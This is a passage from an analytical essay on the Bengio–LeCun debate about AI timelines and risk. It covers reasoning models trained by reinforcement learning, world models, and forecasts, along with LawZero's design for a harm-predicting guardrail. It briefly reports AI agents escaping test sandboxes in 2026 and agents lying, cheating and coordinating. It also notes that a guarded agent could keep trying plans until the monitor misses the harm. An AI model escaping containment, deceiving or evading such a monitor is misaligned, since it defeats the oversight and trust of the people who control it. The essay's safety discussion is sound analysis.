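Disagreement between experts can matter more. Bengio recommends calculating the risk for each set of estimates and then averaging the results. Suppose that half the experts give A 90% and D 80%, while the other half give A 10% and are certain that defences will hold. P(A) and P(D) still average 0.5 and 0.9, but the average risk is about 4%, almost double the earlier figure. The experts who expect early arrival also expect weaker defences, and a calculation from the averages misses this.

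### The reply in July 2024

Bengio returned to the pieces still missing from human-level AI in July 2024, after seven months chairing an international scientific report on AI safety, but this time he gave no interval for reaching it. He wrote that progress could continue at the same rate, or it could stall and human-level AI could take decades, and that it was rational to plan for both.

Bengio still agreed that chatbots could not reason and plan as well as people, and that closing the gap might take new breakthroughs. He said the breakthrough would have to combine the knowledge and language skills of GPT-4 with the planning ability of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. But since both systems already existed, he thought nobody could be sure the combination was far away.

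The AlphaGo example is less encouraging than it sounds because, as Bengio notes, the programmers gave AlphaGo the rules of Go. With those rules, it could predict exactly which position any move would lead to. Nobody can give a machine such rules for an office or a battlefield, so it would have to learn them, and a learned world model is what LeCun said was missing.

Elsewhere in the same post, Bengio went further and wrote that most of the scientific principles needed for human-level AI "may have already been found", though he gave little argument for this. In June 2023 he had told Griffiths only that "part of the equation we've figured out". Bengio had shared LeCun's premise in 2023 that nobody knew the principles, but a year later he was less sure how much remained to be discovered.

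## How the dispute stands after the advances of 2025 and 2026

In September 2024, two months after Bengio wrote about combining GPT-4's knowledge with AlphaGo's planning, OpenAI released o1, an LLM it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Other leading laboratories released similar models over the following year. These reasoning models are the best test so far of LeCun's claim that principles were missing, because he and Bengio had agreed in 2023 that LLMs were poor at deliberate reasoning.

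### How LLMs learned to reason

OpenAI kept its method to itself, but the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) published one in *DeepSeek-R1*. Engineers start with an LLM that has already learned to predict text. They give it a mathematics problem with a known answer and have it write a batch of solutions, including the working. A simple program checks the final answers and gives each solution a reward r, say 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The engineers then adjust the model to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. The strength of the adjustment for solution i depends on

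A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

If two of eight solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each right solution and −0.6 for each wrong one. In one experiment, DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning, but during training its reasoning grew longer, it began to recheck its own steps, and its score on a hard American school maths competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

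Reasoning models are still autoregressive, but they often do better when they write more, because they use some of the extra tokens to find and correct mistakes. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors implies that they should do worse.

Reinforcement learning is decades old, and researchers already knew in 2022 that LLMs did better when they wrote out intermediate steps. The new finding was that combining the two worked so well with such a crude reward. Either this finding counts as a new principle, in which case researchers found it about 15 months after the Munk Debate, or a good deal of deliberate reasoning required no undiscovered principle. Both possibilities favor Bengio on this point, since he had suggested in 2023 that "minor algorithmic changes" might be enough.

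LeCun has not accepted this. In a December 2025 interview, *EP20* (2025), he described the industry's plan as more LLM training, more synthetic data, thousands of human tutors and "new tweaks on RL", meaning reinforcement learning. He said of this path to superintelligence, "It's just never going to work." Reinforcement learning is clearly limited by its need for an easy and reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't easily check whether a research plan is good.

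### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has unusually good tools for checking results. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, "working with Claude", Anthropic's LLM (quoted in Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. Independent mathematicians ran several of these checking programs on it the next day and confirmed it (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

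MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began in an easier area of mathematics, then directed the search towards another, where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because an expert chose the direction, the proof is not evidence that Claude could run a research programme alone. But nobody had written the proof before, so Claude cannot have retrieved it from its training text.

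LeCun had already allowed for results like this. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, he said that outside narrow domains, LLMs work largely as advanced information retrieval systems (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, 2026). In Seoul on 12 October, he said that AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026).

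That exception is reasonable, and LeCun made it five weeks before the proof, but it covers a lot. Programs can check work most easily in mathematics and software, which helps explain why reinforcement learning succeeded there first. These fields also make up much of what AI researchers do. Bengio's threshold in July 2024 was an AI that matched the best AI researchers, and an AI could get much of the way there with the skills LeCun exempts.

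### Robots and driving

If LeCun is right about common sense, physical tasks should be the hardest ones for AI. In Delhi, he asked why AI could pass the bar exam and win mathematical olympiads when there were still no domestic robots, or self-driving cars that could learn in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. Driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several American cities, but their developers had needed far more than 20 hours of driving to train them. LeCun also said that an AI should have been able to learn to drive by imitating millions of hours of human driving, but that this "hasn't actually happened". His point about how quickly people learn has held up better than his point about reasoning.

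### LeCun's bet on world models

In November 2025 LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving Meta after 12 years, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He then co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris to build world models and is its executive chairman. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026.

The best-known result of LeCun's approach is V-JEPA 2, a world model that he and his colleagues released in June 2025, while he was at Meta. It learned from over a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. LeCun had been asking for this kind of quick learning, though the task was very simple. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), researchers in his circle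 posted preprints in late May 2026 that included a proof supporting JEPA's training target but also showed that current models were still brittle.

LeCun has indicated that AMI Labs may have no product for about five years. FutureSearch forecasts a median date of May 2028 for the lab's first public release and estimates a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028.

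LeCun's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive is still vague. At Davos in January 2026 he said that training LLMs would never produce it, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it in "five to 10 years", as Fortune (2026) reported. A month later in Delhi, LeCun said human-level AI was still years away, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026). When asked there about superintelligence, LeCun, who was 65, answered "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime. That sounds a little more distant than his 2023 statement to Ng that machines would match or surpass people in the next few decades, but the two are compatible.

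He is much more definite about the route. In a lecture at Brown University (2026) he said that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, and called the idea "complete BS". At the end of November the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), on an interview in which he supported this with a calculation. A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and about two megabytes a second travel down the optic nerve:

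16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both to about 100 terabytes and concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't prove that text alone will never be enough. Much of what a child sees in one second repeats what it saw the second before, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Children born blind also develop human-level intelligence, though they learn from touch and sound. Developers already train many LLMs on images as well as text. If they can add video and simulated bodies to the same kind of model, LeCun could be right about text but wrong that the field needs a different architecture.

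LeCun's company, AMI Labs, also somewhat weakens his objection. If it succeeds, he will have found some of the principles whose absence made the worry premature, and Bengio's Claim 3 is that a potentially rogue AI could be built "as soon as" the required principles are known. FutureSearch's odds suggest that AMI Labs is unlikely to succeed in the next two years, but LeCun has raised a billion dollars to look for these principles, so he presumably thinks he can find them.

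### Whether a safe AI should have goals

Bengio also launched an organisation, the non-profit LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that it later received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a version of the AI without goals that Bengio proposed in May 2023, which is meant to explain and predict the world. In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) described LawZero's formal safety case for using such a system to monitor other companies' models and block dangerous actions.

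In outline, such a guardrail estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if

P(harm | action, situation) > t

where t is a threshold that people choose. The choice is difficult. With t at 1 in 10,000, an agent that took a million actions a day, each just below the threshold, could still cause about 100 harmful events daily.

After Bengio spoke at the Delhi summit in February 2026, he and LeCun argued on Facebook about whether a safe AI should have goals at all. In 2023 they had mostly argued about whether there was anything to worry about yet. LeCun's design gives an AI goals and adds guardrails to the cost function it minimises. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and contrasted them with LLMs, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. Bengio wants to keep the part that understands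 the world separate from any part that acts.

Both designs need an accurate world model, and both go wrong if it mispredicts harm. LeCun's planner searches through many plans for the one that best meets its objectives, so it will tend to find plans whose harm the world model has missed. Bengio's Scientist AI, a predictor with no goals, doesn't search for such plans. This advantage shrinks once the predictor is guarding an agent, because the agent can try one plan after another until the predictor misses the harm in one. Scientist AI would also be less useful on its own, since companies want AI that does things. LeCun could fairly say that somebody will build goal-directed AI anyway, so researchers should learn to make it safe.

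In 2026 AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had left the test environments meant to contain them. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. He may well be right about the cause. But his reassurance in 2023 relied on developers testing early systems in sandboxes and noticing problems there, so bad sandboxes at leading companies are evidence against it. The incidents don't support Bengio's claims about superintelligence, because these agents are not superintelligent.

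LeCun's aviation analogy had also changed. In 2023 he said nobody could make jets safe before inventing them. In Seoul he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets, and that developers could fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. With this comparison he was no longer arguing that safety work was premature. He was also relying on fine-tuning, which in Paris he had contrasted with safety by design.

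By autumn 2026 Bengio was arguing mainly from how existing agents behaved, and much less from predicted dates. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that September, treated incidents of this behaviour as part of a longer history of misalignment. Bengio then told AI researchers, in the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), that he used to think of catastrophic risks as "a remote problem" that others would fix in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning. That may be true of him, but whether LeCun's arguments are correct doesn't depend on Bengio's motives. In late November he was still warning of "huge dangers", according to CBS News.

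Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. It called the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because they did very well on some difficult tasks but failed at some that seem simple. LeCun would agree with that description.

### The forecasts of 2023

LeCun's bet that autoregressive LLMs would disappear within five years ends in mid-2028. About a year and a half remains, and the leading models are still autoregressive. FutureSearch's 15% probability is only for a world model beating them on one benchmark, whereas LLMs would disappear only if almost the whole industry switched. LeCun will very probably lose, unless he counts an LLM with a world model attached as something other than an autoregressive LLM.

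Few people foresaw how well reinforcement learning would work, so it would be unfair to fault LeCun for missing it. But his formula was already a weak argument for the bet in 2023. Five years was also very little time for companies to abandon a technology that was selling well.

His other dated forecast, from December 2023, was that human-level AI was "clearly not in the next 5 years". That has held for three years so far. If Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years is right, human-level AI will arrive in 2031 at the earliest, about two years after LeCun's five years end. But shortly before LeCun spoke in Delhi, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that early versions of superintelligence could emerge within a few years, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. Altman has a company to promote, but the forecasts differ so much that LeCun's "clearly" looks too confident.

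Bengio was just as confident that superhuman AI would not arrive in the early years. His interval starts in mid-2028, and if it leaves equal probability on either side, he gave only a 2.5% chance of an earlier arrival. Altman's suggestion doesn't count against Bengio's forecast, because a few years from February 2026 could easily be later than mid-2028.

Nothing so far can confirm Bengio's interval. Someone who accepted it in 2023 would have put the probability of no superhuman AI by now at 97.5% or more, and someone who thought such AI was a century away would have been nearly certain of the same outcome. Its absence in December 2026 therefore barely distinguishes the two views. Other experts' current forecasts are a better check. Hassabis's range, 2031 to 2036, falls well inside the interval, but he is only one forecaster and runs a company trying to build such an AI. LeCun's answer in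 Delhi, that superintelligence would possibly not come in his lifetime, suggests a much higher probability of a date after 2043 than the 2.5% Bengio allowed. Superintelligence is a higher bar than superhuman AI, which explains part of the difference, though probably not all of it.
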